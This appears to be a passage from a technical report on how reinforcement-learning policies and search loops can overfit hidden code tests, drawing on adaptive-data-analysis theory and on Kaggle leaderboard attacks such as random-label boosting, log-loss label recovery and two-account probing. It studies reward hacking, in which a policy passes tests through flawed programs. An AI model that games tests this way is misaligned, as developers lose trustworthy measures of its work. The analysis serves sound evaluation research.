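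### When the policy already has a correct program

One argument for pass/fail rewards is that they are easiest to query when the policy has least to gain from knowing the tests. The student could ask about any input only because the rest of the squaring function was correct. A program that is wrong on most inputs earns 0 whatever special case its author adds, so its score reveals almost nothing about a particular test. Once the policy has a correct program, it already earns the full reward, so knowing the tests cannot earn it more.

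GRPO strengthens this argument because it provides no learning signal when every program in a group passes. *RLVP* (2026) describes this weakness for outcome rewards in general.

The argument is convincing for copying tests but not for finding gaps in them. The policy writes many programs that are right on most inputs and wrong on a few, such as the one that prints 0 for lists of only negative numbers. Each program's score can accidentally reveal whether the suite covers its flaw.

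At this stage, the policy may produce no correct programs for a hard problem, and the only ones that pass may be flawed programs that the missing test would have caught. GRPO will then strongly reinforce these flawed programs, even if the policy hasn't identified which test is missing.

### Which problems are exposed

Problems with few tests and few possible answers are the most exposed. Suppose every one of the 160 rollouts in the running example were an independent blind guess at the whole table of answers. The chance that at least one of them would earn a pass/fail reward is then:

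| Tests in the suite | Two possible answers | Four possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.4% | 14% |
| 10 | 14% | 0.015% |
| 20 | 0.015% | about 1 in 7 billion |

The program must also be able to tell the test inputs apart. The policy never sees these inputs, so it has to guess conditions that separate them. This is simple if the input is one number from 1 to 10, because a table can cover every possible input. If the input is a list of thousands of integers, the program can only group lists by some general property, such as their length or the sign of the first number. It gives the same answer to every test in a group, so it can pass only if those tests have the same correct answer.

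Some developers remove the problems that are easiest to pass without solving before training begins. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) drops code problems with fewer than five tests because they are more prone to false positives. *Teaching LLM to Reason* (2025) removes questions with answers such as "Yes" or "No" and "Alice" or "Bob". Its model states the answer directly instead of writing a program, so guessing between two equally likely answers would earn the reward half the time.

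Five tests is a low minimum for problems that return for many epochs. A blind guess at five yes/no answers has a 1 in 32 chance of passing, so a single guess will probably fail, but at least one of 160 guesses will almost certainly pass. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* also required at least five tests, but applied the rule to its validation and test problems, where the system had only 10 submissions per problem.

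Short test suites are weaker than they appear in the table, because real policies do not guess blindly. A shortcut that gives the right answer on 90% of inputs passes five independent tests 59% of the time, ten tests 35% of the time and 20 tests 12% of the time. It needs no table of answers and no knowledge of the test inputs, and it can pass even when the answers are numbers too long to guess.

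## What does statistical theory say about reusing held-out data?

If a policy tries enough flawed programs, a few will pass the hidden tests by luck, and their scores will overstate how well they work. Researchers face the same problem with a holdout, which is data set aside to check a result. The check is valid only while the result does not depend on the holdout. Once a researcher uses one answer from the holdout to choose the next question, that question is an adaptive query, and the usual error bars no longer apply. Adaptive data analysis is the theory of how large the error can then become.

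The theory applies to code if the hidden tests are n independent random draws from all the tests their author might have written. Each program then has a true pass rate on all those possible tests and a measured pass rate on the n drawn tests. The theory bounds the difference between these two rates.

### Questions fixed in advance

Suppose a developer writes k programs before anyone draws the tests. For any one of them, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that the measured pass rate exceeds the true one by r or more:

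chance ≤ exp(−2nr²)

The chance that at least one of the k programs is that lucky is at most the sum of their separate chances, a step known as the union bound. If the developer accepts a total chance of β, setting k × exp(−2nr²) equal to β and solving for r gives

r = sqrt( ln(k/β) / (2n) )

The error grows like sqrt(log k / n), so extra questions add little to it. With 500 tests and β = 5%, the error is 0.055 for one program, 0.083 for 50 and 0.13 for a million. Hardt and Ullman (2014) note in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* that the number of fixed questions a sample can answer accurately is nearly exponential in n.

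### Why adaptive questions cost more

The union bound requires the list of programs to be fixed before the tests are drawn. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of what goes wrong otherwise. An analyst has n records with d numerical attributes, all of them noise with a true average of zero. The analyst checks whether each attribute's average in the sample is above or below zero. By chance, about half are slightly above and half slightly below. The analyst then builds a score that adds the attributes with positive averages and subtracts the others.

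Each attribute's average is off by roughly 1/sqrt(n), and the combined score gives all d errors the same sign, so they add up. The score's true average is still zero, but its average in the sample is about 0.8 × sqrt(d/n) standard deviations. The analyst could have written down the d questions about single attributes in advance. Only the last question was adaptive, and it raised the error from the order of sqrt(log k / n) to sqrt(k / n). For k = 500 questions and n = 10,000 records, these are about 0.025 and 0.22.

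In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), the same team simulated this in a more familiar setting. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. The simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest by vote into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets, although no classifier can do better than 50% on new data. The holdout did not expose the overfitting because the analyst had already used it to choose the attributes.

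Reusing held-out data causes less overfitting when each test has many possible answers. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) considers a learner that guesses labels for n test points and receives its overall accuracy after each of k attempts. With m equally likely labels, its accuracy can exceed chance by at most on the order of sqrt(k/(mn)) or k/n, whichever is larger, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) gives efficient algorithms that reach this limit. For 10,000 test points and 50 attempts, going from two labels to 200 lowers the limit from about 0.05 to 0.005. This agrees with the earlier finding that YES/NO problems are the most exposed. However, the limit assumes that the learner starts with no information about the right labels, and a policy that can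 partly solve a problem has already ruled out most of the answers.

### Counting the possible transcripts

The union bound still works if it covers every program the learner might have submitted. Suppose a learner receives pass/fail scores and makes no random choices. Its first program is always the same. Its second depends on the first score, so it is one of two. Its third is one of four, and so on. The learner's rules fix this whole tree of programs before the author draws any tests, and the scores only determine which branch the learner follows.

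Dwork and colleagues turn this into the description-length bound, which takes a few lines to prove. After k pass/fail scores there are 2^k possible transcripts, and each one leads to a particular final program. Call a suite bad for a transcript if that program's measured pass rate on the suite exceeds its true pass rate by r or more. The program does not depend on the draw of the tests, so the chance of drawing a bad suite for it is at most some small number δ. The actual run follows one of the 2^k transcripts, so

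P(final program overfits) ≤ Σ P(suite is bad for transcript y) ≤ 2^k × δ

where the sum runs over all transcripts y. Hoeffding's inequality supplies δ = exp(−2nr²), and solving for r as before gives

r = sqrt( (k ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2n) )

This formula has k ln 2 where the formula for fixed questions has ln k. The terms differ because an adaptive learner with k yes/no answers is choosing from about 2^k programs instead of k, and ln(2^k) = k ln 2.

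The bound holds for any learning algorithm. It also holds when the policy samples programs at random, as long as the random choices are independent of the tests, because the argument applies separately to each possible outcome of those choices.

The k in this formula is the length of the transcript in bits. The average information from the section on entropy, such as the 46 bits that 160 scores carry at a 5% pass rate, cannot replace it because, as Dwork and colleagues point out, mutual information is too weak to rule out rare events. By their formula, one bit of mutual information can raise the chance of a one-in-a-million event to 2.5%. A one-bit transcript, which has only two possible values, could at most double that chance to two in a million.

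A firm limit on how often one of the two answers can occur does reduce the number of possible transcripts. SparseValidate, a method in the same paper, answers yes/no questions about a holdout and stops after a set number of "yes" answers. If a learner had to stop after its third pass, there would be only 682,801 possible transcripts of 160 scores, so 19.4 bits would be enough to identify one. The Ladder, a leaderboard method discussed in "What did competitors learn by probing leaderboards?", relies on the same kind of count.

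### Thresholdout

Thresholdout, from Dwork and colleagues, lets an analyst reuse a holdout many times by revealing very little about it. It needs a training set, which the analyst can examine freely, and a holdout, which only the algorithm can access. The operator sets a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B. When the analyst asks for an average, such as a classifier's accuracy, the algorithm takes these steps:

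1. If the budget has run out, it stops answering.
2. It computes the average on the training set and on the holdout.
3. It compares the difference between them with T plus some random noise.
4. If the difference is smaller, it returns the training average and leaves the budget alone.
5. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout average plus fresh noise, takes one unit from the budget and redraws part of the noise in the threshold.

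Suppose the threshold T is 0.04. If a classifier scores 70% on the training set and 68% on the holdout, the answer will usually be 70%, and the analyst learns only that the two scores roughly agree. If the holdout score is 55% instead, the answer will be close to 55% and the budget will shrink by one.

The proof that this works relies on differential privacy, a definition from research on protecting personal records. A randomised procedure is ε-differentially private if changing any one record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. An analyst overfits a holdout by exploiting the quirks of its records, and cannot learn those quirks if no single record noticeably affects the answers.

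The privacy guarantee also holds when the analyst chooses questions based on earlier answers, because anything computed from private answers, including the next question, is itself private. Privacy losses add up across answers, and the operator can calculate the total. In Thresholdout, this total depends on the budget B, not on the number of questions. Thresholdout can therefore use a holdout of n records to answer a number of questions exponential in n, as long as the number that overfit grows more slowly than n².

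In the coin-flip simulation, Thresholdout with T = 0.04 kept the analyst from overfitting the holdout and reported an accuracy within about 0.04 of the true value. When 20 of the attributes had a weak but real correlation with the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

The guarantee requires far more data than the simulation used. For 160 questions, a budget of ten, an error of at most 0.1 and 95% confidence, the constants in the theorem imply a holdout of about 14.5 million records. Giving each question its own fresh records would take only about 65,000 in total. Dwork and colleagues say the values in the proof are not meant for direct use, and they ran the simulation with less noise.

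Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, found more generally that worst-case bounds often do no better than splitting the data. Their alternative, Guess and Check, lets the analyst propose an answer with an error margin and checks it against the holdout. A failed check widens the margins that later guesses need, while a correct guess has little effect on them. The proof again works by counting possible transcripts. In their experiments, the margins were orders of magnitude better than the worst-case ones.

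Neither method transfers easily to a suite of 20 tests. Even with a budget of one, Thresholdout would need a noise level of 1 to reach ε = 0.1, and that equals the full range of the scores, which run from 0 to 1.

The idea behind the EffectiveRounds algorithm, from the first paper by Dwork and colleagues, fits training better because questions often arrive in batches, as GRPO's do. The 16 programs in a group do not depend on each other's scores, so the running example has 160 questions but only ten rounds. The algorithm splits the data into one set per round and a separate set for checks. It answers from the first set until a check shows that the answers have become unreliable, then moves to the next. The amount of data it needs grows with the number of rounds, but only logarithmically with the number of questions. "How often should problems return and tests be replaced?" covers the corresponding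 choice in training.

### The limits of any method

Thresholdout can answer so many questions because most of its answers reveal almost nothing. By contrast, a method that must give an accurate number every time, however badly the question overfits, can handle about n adaptive questions if it reports exact averages. Dwork and colleagues proved that adding independent noise to each answer raises this to about n².

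Hardt and Ullman proved that no efficient method can accurately answer about n³ adaptive questions from n records. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to the order of n², so adding noise is close to the best an efficient method can do. Both results assume, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A method with unlimited computing time can answer far more questions, unless the records have so many attributes that it also fails at about n².

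The proofs construct an analyst who knows the population and tries to learn which records are in the sample. The analyst's questions work like the watermarks that let a company trace a pirated film to the customer who leaked it. In Hardt and Ullman's version, accurate answers to about n² such questions reveal one record. The analyst leaves that record out of later questions and repeats the process until only a few unknown records remain. Answers based on so few records are bound to be inaccurate, so the analyst can easily find a question that the method gets badly wrong.

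GRPO does not plan its programs this way, so the theorems do not predict that a policy will reconstruct its tests. They do rule out any practical scoring rule that stays accurate for every possible learner and an unlimited number of questions. To get a guarantee, a developer has to limit the questions, limit the answers or know something about the learner.

### How one-bit comparisons inflate a score

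Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, applies this theory to programs that improve in rounds. ("Do search loops fit themselves to tests they know only by score?" covers the paper's experiments with graphics-processor code.) In each round, a learner submits a program, and the evaluator scores it on the same pool of N instances and returns some feedback. If the instances are independent random draws and the feedback adds up to k bits, then with probability at least 1 − β no submitted program's measured score exceeds its true score by more than

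r = R × sqrt( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) )

Here R is the payoff range, the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores, and r is the radius of the guarantee. This is the same description-length bound, with k + 1 instead of k because it covers the starting program as well as every program the learner might submit.

Gallego gives an example of a search that runs for 10 rounds on 3 configurations and receives one bit of feedback per round. At 95% confidence, the error bound is 1.33 times the payoff range. This guarantees nothing, because the error can't exceed the range. Reducing the bound to 0.1 times the range would take about 530 configurations. If the evaluator instead returned a detailed measurement for each configuration, the total feedback would grow to 1,920 bits, and the same bound would take about 67,000 configurations.

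A large radius only means that there is no guarantee, so Gallego also proves that a learner can reach inflation of this order. The proof assumes that programs can tell which of m equally likely groups an instance belongs to, and can perform g better than a reference program on some groups and g worse on others.

The learner arranges the groups in pairs. For each pair, it submits a program that does better on one group, worse on the other and the same as the reference everywhere else. It asks only whether this program scores at least as well as the reference. A "yes" means that the pool contains at least as many instances from the favoured group. After m/2 such comparisons, the learner writes a program that does better on the more common group in every pair and worse on the rarer one. Over the whole population, the gains and losses cancel, so its true score equals the reference's. On the pool,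 its expected score is higher by at least

(g/8) × sqrt(m/N)

provided that m is no more than a quarter of N. The learner used k = m/2 bits, so the inflation is of the order of sqrt(k/N), the same as in the upper bound. With 48 instances, 12 groups and g equal to half the payoff range, six comparisons guarantee an expected inflation of about 3% of the range. In Gallego's simulation, they produced about 14%.

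Instances are easy to recognise when the inputs can take only a few values. Gallego proves that if the inputs come from a vast range and no single one is likely, a program that names L of them can inflate its expected score by at most 2gL × sqrt(μ/N), where μ is the probability of the most likely input.

But the proof does not cover programs that sort inputs by a general property. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely inputs and 50 bits of feedback, sorting inputs into ranges produced more than 40 times as much inflation as naming individual inputs. A program in the running example could also sort inputs by length or sign, so having many possible inputs gives only partial protection.

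### The bound applied to training

The table applies the two formulas for r to training, at 95% confidence and with all scores between 0 and 1. The fixed-question radius does not depend on how detailed the answers are, because the answers cannot influence the questions.

| Setting | Instances | Answers | Bits | Radius, fixed questions | Radius, adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, pass/fail reward | 20 tests | 160 | 160 | 0.45 | 1.69 |
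| Running example, fractional reward | 20 tests | 160 | 703 | 0.45 | 3.50 |
| Sealed problems, one-bit answers | 500 problems | 50 | 50 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Sealed problems, exact scores | 500 problems | 50 | 448 | 0.08 | 0.56 |

In the running example, the radius is about 1.7, but the scale only goes up to 1, so the bound rules out nothing. The radius passes 1 during the fourth epoch. Lowering it to 0.1 for 160 pass/fail rewards would require about 5,730 tests for this one problem.

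Part of the problem is that 20 tests are too few even without reuse. A program with a true pass rate of q passes 20 independent tests with probability q^20, which gives a sharper bound for a program that passes them all. If someone chose the program before the tests existed, a perfect score implies a true pass rate of at least 86% at 95% confidence. After 160 adaptive pass/fail scores, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only 0.3%.

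Holding out whole problems works better. Suppose a developer holds out 500 problems and evaluates checkpoints on them 50 times during training, each time learning only whether the current checkpoint beats the previous best. The radius is then about 0.20, so a checkpoint that solves 70% of the held-out problems would solve at least about 50% of new problems from the same source. If the developer instead sees the exact number of problems solved, each answer can take 501 values and the radius rises to 0.56. In both cases, the guarantee covers only success on new problems and does not limit leakage about the training problems' tests.

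These radii allow for the worst possible learner. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), which applies the transcript count to AI agents that do machine-learning research, cites several studies in which reused benchmarks produced less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. Rogers and colleagues tested whether loose proofs might explain such a gap. For a simple method that adds noise to every answer, they found a strategy whose error came within a factor of 2.5 of their bound, even with 50,000 questions about 5,000 records. Better proofs could not lower that bound by much, so any large improvement must come from assumptions about the learner.

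One such assumption is that the queries resemble each other. Rogers and colleagues mention a 2019 result by Mania and colleagues that tightens the union bound when queries overlap heavily. GRPO may benefit from this, since its groups often contain near-identical responses, but nobody can tell how much from the number of rewards.

### Code tests are not random draws

Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent draws from one population, and most code tests are not drawn that way. Test writers pick them by hand to catch particular mistakes, so a suite often represents no population, and its "true pass rate" then has no clear meaning.

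Hand-picked tests can be better than random ones. If positive and negative numbers are equally likely, a random list of ten numbers is entirely negative about once in 1,000 draws. Twenty random tests would probably include no such list, but a careful author would add one. A program that wrongly prints 0 for these lists would have a true pass rate of about 99.9% on random tests, so even a radius of zero would not show that it is correct.

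Tests in the same suite are often alike, so a program that passes one tends to pass the others. If 20 tests amount to only five different ones, the radius doubles. A small, fixed pool also makes the tests easier to recognize. Gallego notes that with three fixed configurations, a program can identify each one exactly, so the inflation can be as large as the payoff range.

The number of transcripts does not depend on whether the tests were drawn at random, so the factor of 2^k also applies to a hand-picked suite. Dwork and colleagues prove their version for data from any source. But for a hand-picked suite, nobody knows δ, the chance that the suite would overstate the quality of a program chosen without any knowledge of the tests.

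A developer can restore the assumption by drawing every test independently from a generator. The population is then the generator's output, and the bound limits how much a policy can overfit to the particular tests used to score it. The bound does not limit how much the policy can exploit patterns that recur across the generator's tests, because those patterns are part of the population.

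## What did competitors learn by probing leaderboards?

Machine-learning competitions are the best-documented case of people learning from repeated scores on hidden answers. Kaggle, the most widely used platform, has hosted them since 2010. Contestants typically get labelled training examples and a test set without labels. They submit predictions for the whole test set as often as the rules allow and receive a score for each submission.

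Kaggle splits the test set into a public part and a private part, and does not tell contestants which examples are in each. A leaderboard shows scores on the public part during the competition, while scores on the private part stay secret until the end and decide who wins. If the split is random, the private part works like a suite of fresh tests, and the difference between a submission's public and private accuracy corresponds to the fresh-test gap.

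### Climbing with random guesses

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how a contestant can climb the public leaderboard without looking at the data. In their boosting attack, every label is 0 or 1, and the contestant takes three steps:

1. Submit k lists of random labels.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each example, take the majority vote of the kept lists, and submit the result.

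With 4,000 public labels, a random list scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. The kept lists are the higher-scoring half, and they average about 50.6%. Each is only a weak guide to the public labels, but their errors are independent, so a majority vote is much more accurate than any single list. After 1,000 submissions, about 500 lists are kept, and by a standard approximation their majority vote gets about 61% of the public labels right.

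The vote is still right only half the time on the private labels, because the public scores never depended on them. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of them public. The public score kept improving with more submissions, while the score on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance.

They prove that with probability 2/3 the gain is at least of the order of sqrt(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of public labels. Four times as many submissions therefore double the gain, as long as the gain is small. The gain grows at the same rate in the earlier example of an analyst who adds up noisy attributes, and this is close to the worst case. For 1,000 one-bit answers about 4,000 labels, the transcript bound allows an error of about 0.29, and the attack achieves 0.11.

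The attack needs only one bit from each score: whether the list did better than chance. Rounding the scores therefore does little to stop it. The proof still holds if the reported scores are off by as much as 1/sqrt(n), or about 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which is precise enough for the attack on any test set of up to 10 billion labels.

### The Ladder

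Blum and Hardt's remedy is a leaderboard that usually gives no new information. The organiser chooses a step size, and the Ladder handles each submission as follows:

1. It computes the submission's score on the public labels.
2. It compares that score with the one on the leaderboard.
3. If the new score is better by more than the step size, it rounds the new score to a multiple of the step size and displays it.
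4. Otherwise, it displays the old score again.

Suppose the step size is 0.01 and the leaderboard shows 0.70. Submissions that score 0.706 and 0.52 both leave the display unchanged, so the contestant cannot tell the two results apart. A submission that scores 0.713 changes the display to 0.71.

The proof counts transcripts, as in the previous section. A score between 0 and 1 can rise by the step size only a limited number of times, so a full record of the leaderboard needs to list only those few rises. With a step size of 0.1 and 1,000 submissions, about 180 bits are enough. Exact scores on 4,000 labels would take about 12,000 bits. A smaller step size makes the display more precise but lets more information out. With the best choice, the error is at most of the order of

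(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

so the number of submissions hardly matters. No method can do better than the order of sqrt(log k / n), even if the contestant chooses all k submissions in advance.

The Ladder guarantees an accurate estimate only of the best submission so far, so it does not contradict the proofs that no efficient method can accurately answer more than about n² adaptive questions from n samples. The guarantee is also weak at realistic sizes. For 1,000 submissions and 4,000 labels, the constants in the theorem give an error bound of about 0.25, far larger than the difference between good contestants' scores.

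The Ladder did much better than this in the simulation. Blum and Hardt used a version that sets its own step size by testing whether an improvement is larger than chance would usually produce. They also adapted the attack so that the vote included only lists that raised the displayed score. Each rise makes the next one less likely, so few lists qualify. The displayed score stayed within the range that the luckiest random list would reach, about 2.6 points above chance for 1,000 lists.

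Blum and Hardt then replayed a real competition in which 200 teams predicted the quality of photos. They ran the Ladder on 1,785 submissions, with 3,600 public and 8,400 private examples. Among the top ten, two submissions changed places in the private ranking and three in the public one, and the differences were not statistically significant. This shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest competition, but not that it prevents overfitting, because these contestants had hardly overfitted without it.

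Later work found weaknesses in the earlier leaderboard algorithms. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a flaw that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) proposes another algorithm and presents an attack that does more damage to the earlier algorithms than to the new one.

Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, broke the version that sets its own step size. The attacker starts with a list of half ones and half zeros, then swaps a single one with a single zero in each new submission. The formula for the step size explains why this works. It depends on how much the new list differs from the old one, so for two nearly identical lists the required improvement is tiny. A swap that corrects two labels raises the score by 2/n, while the threshold is only about 1.4/n. The attacker can therefore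 correct the list two labels at a time. (Changing one label would not work, because the gain of 1/n exactly equals the threshold.)

### Two accounts are enough

Even a leaderboard that shows no scores can leak test labels. Zheng considers one that displays only exact ranks, based on each account's best submission. An attacker submits a random list of labels from account A, then uses account B to submit the same list with one label changed. The ranks show which list is better, which reveals the correct value of that label. The attacker then changes another label in the better list and submits it from the account that is behind. If that account overtakes the other, the new label is correct. Otherwise, the original was correct. Repeating this gives a perfect score on n labels in at most n + 1 submissions.

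Extra accounts also weaken the Ladder, because each has its own displayed score. Zheng proves that if a contestant has M accounts, the error is at most of the order of

(M log k / n)^(1/3)

The number of submissions k is inside the logarithm, but M is not. In the extreme case, where a contestant opens a new account for every submission, the Ladder always reports a score, as an ordinary leaderboard does. Zheng simulated this with 1,000 labels, using a boosting attack that reverses the below-average lists instead of discarding them. The public score rose from 0.5 to 0.8 within 1,000 submissions.

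Because of the cube root, high precision requires many examples even with one account. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Zheng estimates that a precision of 0.1 requires 1,000 examples and a precision of 0.01 requires a million.

### A finer score gives away more

The boosting attack reveals a little about every label at once, whereas Whitehill (2018), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, recovered a few labels at a time with certainty. This was possible because the competition scored predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability a contestant gave to the right class.

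For a single image with three classes, a contestant could submit probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The log-loss is then 0.69, 1.20 or 1.61, depending on the right class, so one score reveals the label. For several images, the contestant needs probabilities for which every combination of labels gives a different total. Whitehill found a set that worked for six images, which have 729 (3^6) possible combinations of labels. Whitehill gave equal probabilities to the images not yet probed, so they added a known amount to the total, and the images already solved added almost nothing.

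Whitehill tried this on a 2017 Kaggle competition about cervical cancer screening, which had 512 test images and scored up to five submissions per day. In fewer than 100 submissions, the method recovered all 512 labels and reached a log-loss of 0.00000, which put Whitehill fourth out of 848 contestants. Whitehill had not trained a classifier or even downloaded the training images. The final ranking used a larger test set, and these images made up about a quarter of it. Whitehill had no labels for the rest and fell to 225th place.

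The 512 labels contain about 812 bits, so each submission revealed more than eight bits on average. If the competition had reported only the number of correct labels, recovering them by changing one label at a time would have taken 513 submissions, or more than 100 days at the permitted rate. A cleverer search could have used many fewer, but it would have had to combine evidence from many scores, whereas each log-loss score could be decoded on its own.

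A fractional reward is like the number of correct labels, because every test counts equally. If a developer gave each test its own weight, the reward could work like Whitehill's probabilities, and a single total might reveal exactly which tests a program had passed.

### What happened in ordinary competitions

These attacks show what a determined contestant can do. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined what contestants actually did by comparing public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, submissions that did better on the public examples nearly always did better on the private ones too.

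The busiest of these competitions had 35,247 submissions and showed little sign of overfitting, even among the top 10%. In a speech-recognition competition, contestants made 24,263 submissions against only 3,171 public examples, yet private accuracy among the top 10% was slightly higher than public accuracy. The top submissions in a competition about insurance purchases looked overfitted, but only by about one percentage point.

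Five competitions scored on accuracy had larger gaps. In one, the organisers confirmed that the split was not properly random. In another, all the test data came from seven people. In each of the other three, the public or private part of the test set had 90 to 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, but say that a reliable recommendation needs more research.

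Small effects remain possible. In most of the busiest competitions, large gaps between the two scores were more common than chance alone would produce. Such gaps were also more common among the top submissions than among each team's first submission, as we would expect from slow overfitting. However, the statistical test may exaggerate the effect because it treats submissions as independent, when they often resemble each other.

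*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that contestants can easily overfit a public leaderboard. Part of its evidence comes from competitions selected for having the largest average gaps. These show that large gaps occur, but not how common they are, and Roelofs and colleagues traced most of the gaps they found to small test sets or bad splits.

### New photographs for an old test

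Research benchmarks are reused even more than competitions, and most have no private part. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new test sets for two collections of labelled images that researchers had been using for almost ten years. They took new images from the same sources and followed the original instructions for choosing and labelling them.

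Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, a collection of smaller images. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. That looks like the result of a decade of overfitting, but Recht and colleagues argue that it is not. They split the difference between the old and new scores into three parts:

- the adaptivity gap, which comes from fitting models to the old test set
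- the distribution gap, which comes from differences in how the two sets were made
- sampling error, which is at most about one point for 10,000 new images

The newer and better models tended to lose less accuracy on the new test sets. If researchers had overfitted the old ones, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most rounds of tuning. Each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Keeping only the easiest of the new candidate images also reproduced the original ImageNet scores almost exactly. The researchers who built the new test sets conclude that the new images were slightly harder.

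The argument does not rule out an adaptivity gap of the same size in every model, but such a gap is unlikely because the models differed so much in age and in how much tuning preceded them.

The size of the distribution gap is the more worrying result for a developer who writes fresh tests. Recht and colleagues followed a documented procedure as closely as they could and still got a gap of more than ten points that had little to do with reuse. A gap that large on fresh tests would look like a serious leak.

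### Why so little overfitting?

One explanation, from Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, is that researchers keep testing nearly the same model. If two models get almost the same images right and wrong, chance will raise or lower their scores together. Testing both is then hardly more likely to produce a misleading score than testing one.

"Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse" compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. Models with the same accuracy but independent errors would have done so on only 62%. The standard union bound guarantees that 257,397 models can share ImageNet's 50,000 test images with every score accurate to within one percentage point. Accounting for the similarity between models raises that number about fourfold.

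A fourfold increase in the number of models is a smaller gain than it seems, because the error depends on the logarithm of that number. Mania and colleagues get to 100 million models by assuming that some images are easy for every model and that the models' errors on the other images are independent. They acknowledge that real models don't fit this assumption exactly. These figures also apply to models chosen in advance. When the choice of each model depends on earlier scores, they prove an improvement only if all the models that could have been chosen, under any sequence of scores, are similar enough. Nobody has checked whether this is true of the models human researchers would choose.

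Similarity is probably only part of the explanation. Blum and Hardt point out that a researcher who uses the test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one is in effect running the Ladder. Mania and colleagues add that the number of classes matters, for the reason given in the previous section.

### How far this applies to training

In the boosting attack, the gain depends on the number of scores per hidden label. On this measure, training looks quite different from an ordinary contestant's experience:

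| Setting | Scores | Hidden items | Scores per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo competition, average team | 9 | 3,600 | 0.0025 |
| Whitehill's attack | under 100 | 512 | under 0.2 |
| Photo competition, all teams | 1,785 | 3,600 | 0.5 |
| Speech competition, all teams | 24,263 | 3,171 | 7.7 |
| Running example, one problem | 160 | 20 | 8 |

The speech competition comes close to the running example only if we combine all its teams' submissions, and no team saw the others' submissions. A policy learns from all 160 scores on a problem. Over 10,000 such problems, it receives 1.6 million scores, while an average team in the photo competition received nine. Twenty tests are also far fewer than the 10,000 examples that Roelofs and colleagues suggest.

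Some benchmarks have even more scores per item. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) mentions that ARC Prize, which runs an abstract-puzzle competition, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, or about 100 per task. The organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

Unlike a policy, competitors can choose their submissions to learn something. Whitehill's method and Zheng's attack with two accounts depend entirely on that choice. The boosting attack does not, because it makes random submissions and keeps the ones that score better. GRPO does something similar when it samples varied programs and makes the above-average ones more likely, so a policy might carry out a crude form of the boosting attack without any plan.

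Suppose a learner could answer each of 20 yes/no tests separately, and its reward was the fraction it got right. If it submitted 160 random sets of answers and took a majority vote among those that scored above half, it would get about 19 of the 20 right. A pass/fail reward would prevent this, since almost every random set would score 0.

A contestant submits a list of labels, so they can also set the label of every example separately. A program can vary its output this way only if it can tell the hidden inputs apart, which makes the boosting attack much harder to carry out in code. A trick that fits one test suite also earns nothing on the other 9,999 problems, while better programming earns reward on many.

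The reassuring evidence from competitions is harder to apply to reinforcement learning because contestants had less reason to rely on the public leaderboard. They learned mainly from labelled training data and used the leaderboard as a check. They also knew the private score would decide the prize, which gave them good reason to distrust a lucky public score. In the running example's training loop, the hidden tests are the only source of reward, and no private score penalizes a program that passes them by luck.

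The Ladder does not fit this loop well either, because it hides most scores and GRPO needs a score for every rollout to compare them. It is better suited to choosing between checkpoints, where it is enough to compare each one with the best so far.

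## Do search loops fit themselves to tests they know only by score?

A language model can improve a program in a search loop while the model's weights stay fixed. The model proposes a program, an evaluator scores it, and the loop keeps the program if it beats the best one so far. The model then reads the results and proposes another.

The model in a search loop reads its scores, so, unlike in GRPO, it can reason about them and choose its next program to learn something about the tests. The model does not retain the scores after the loop ends, so any fit to the tests has to be in the program it produced, where people can look for it.

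Studies from 2026 seem to differ on how much search loops fit themselves to hidden tests. In one, 30% of the improvements failed outside the measured cases. In another, agents queried the same validation data up to several hundred times and hardly overfit to it.

### Graphics programs tuned to the benchmark

Gallego had three models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, write kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor. Ten tasks came from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography. All used Metal, Apple's language for graphics processors. Pretraining data contains very few examples of these tasks in Metal.

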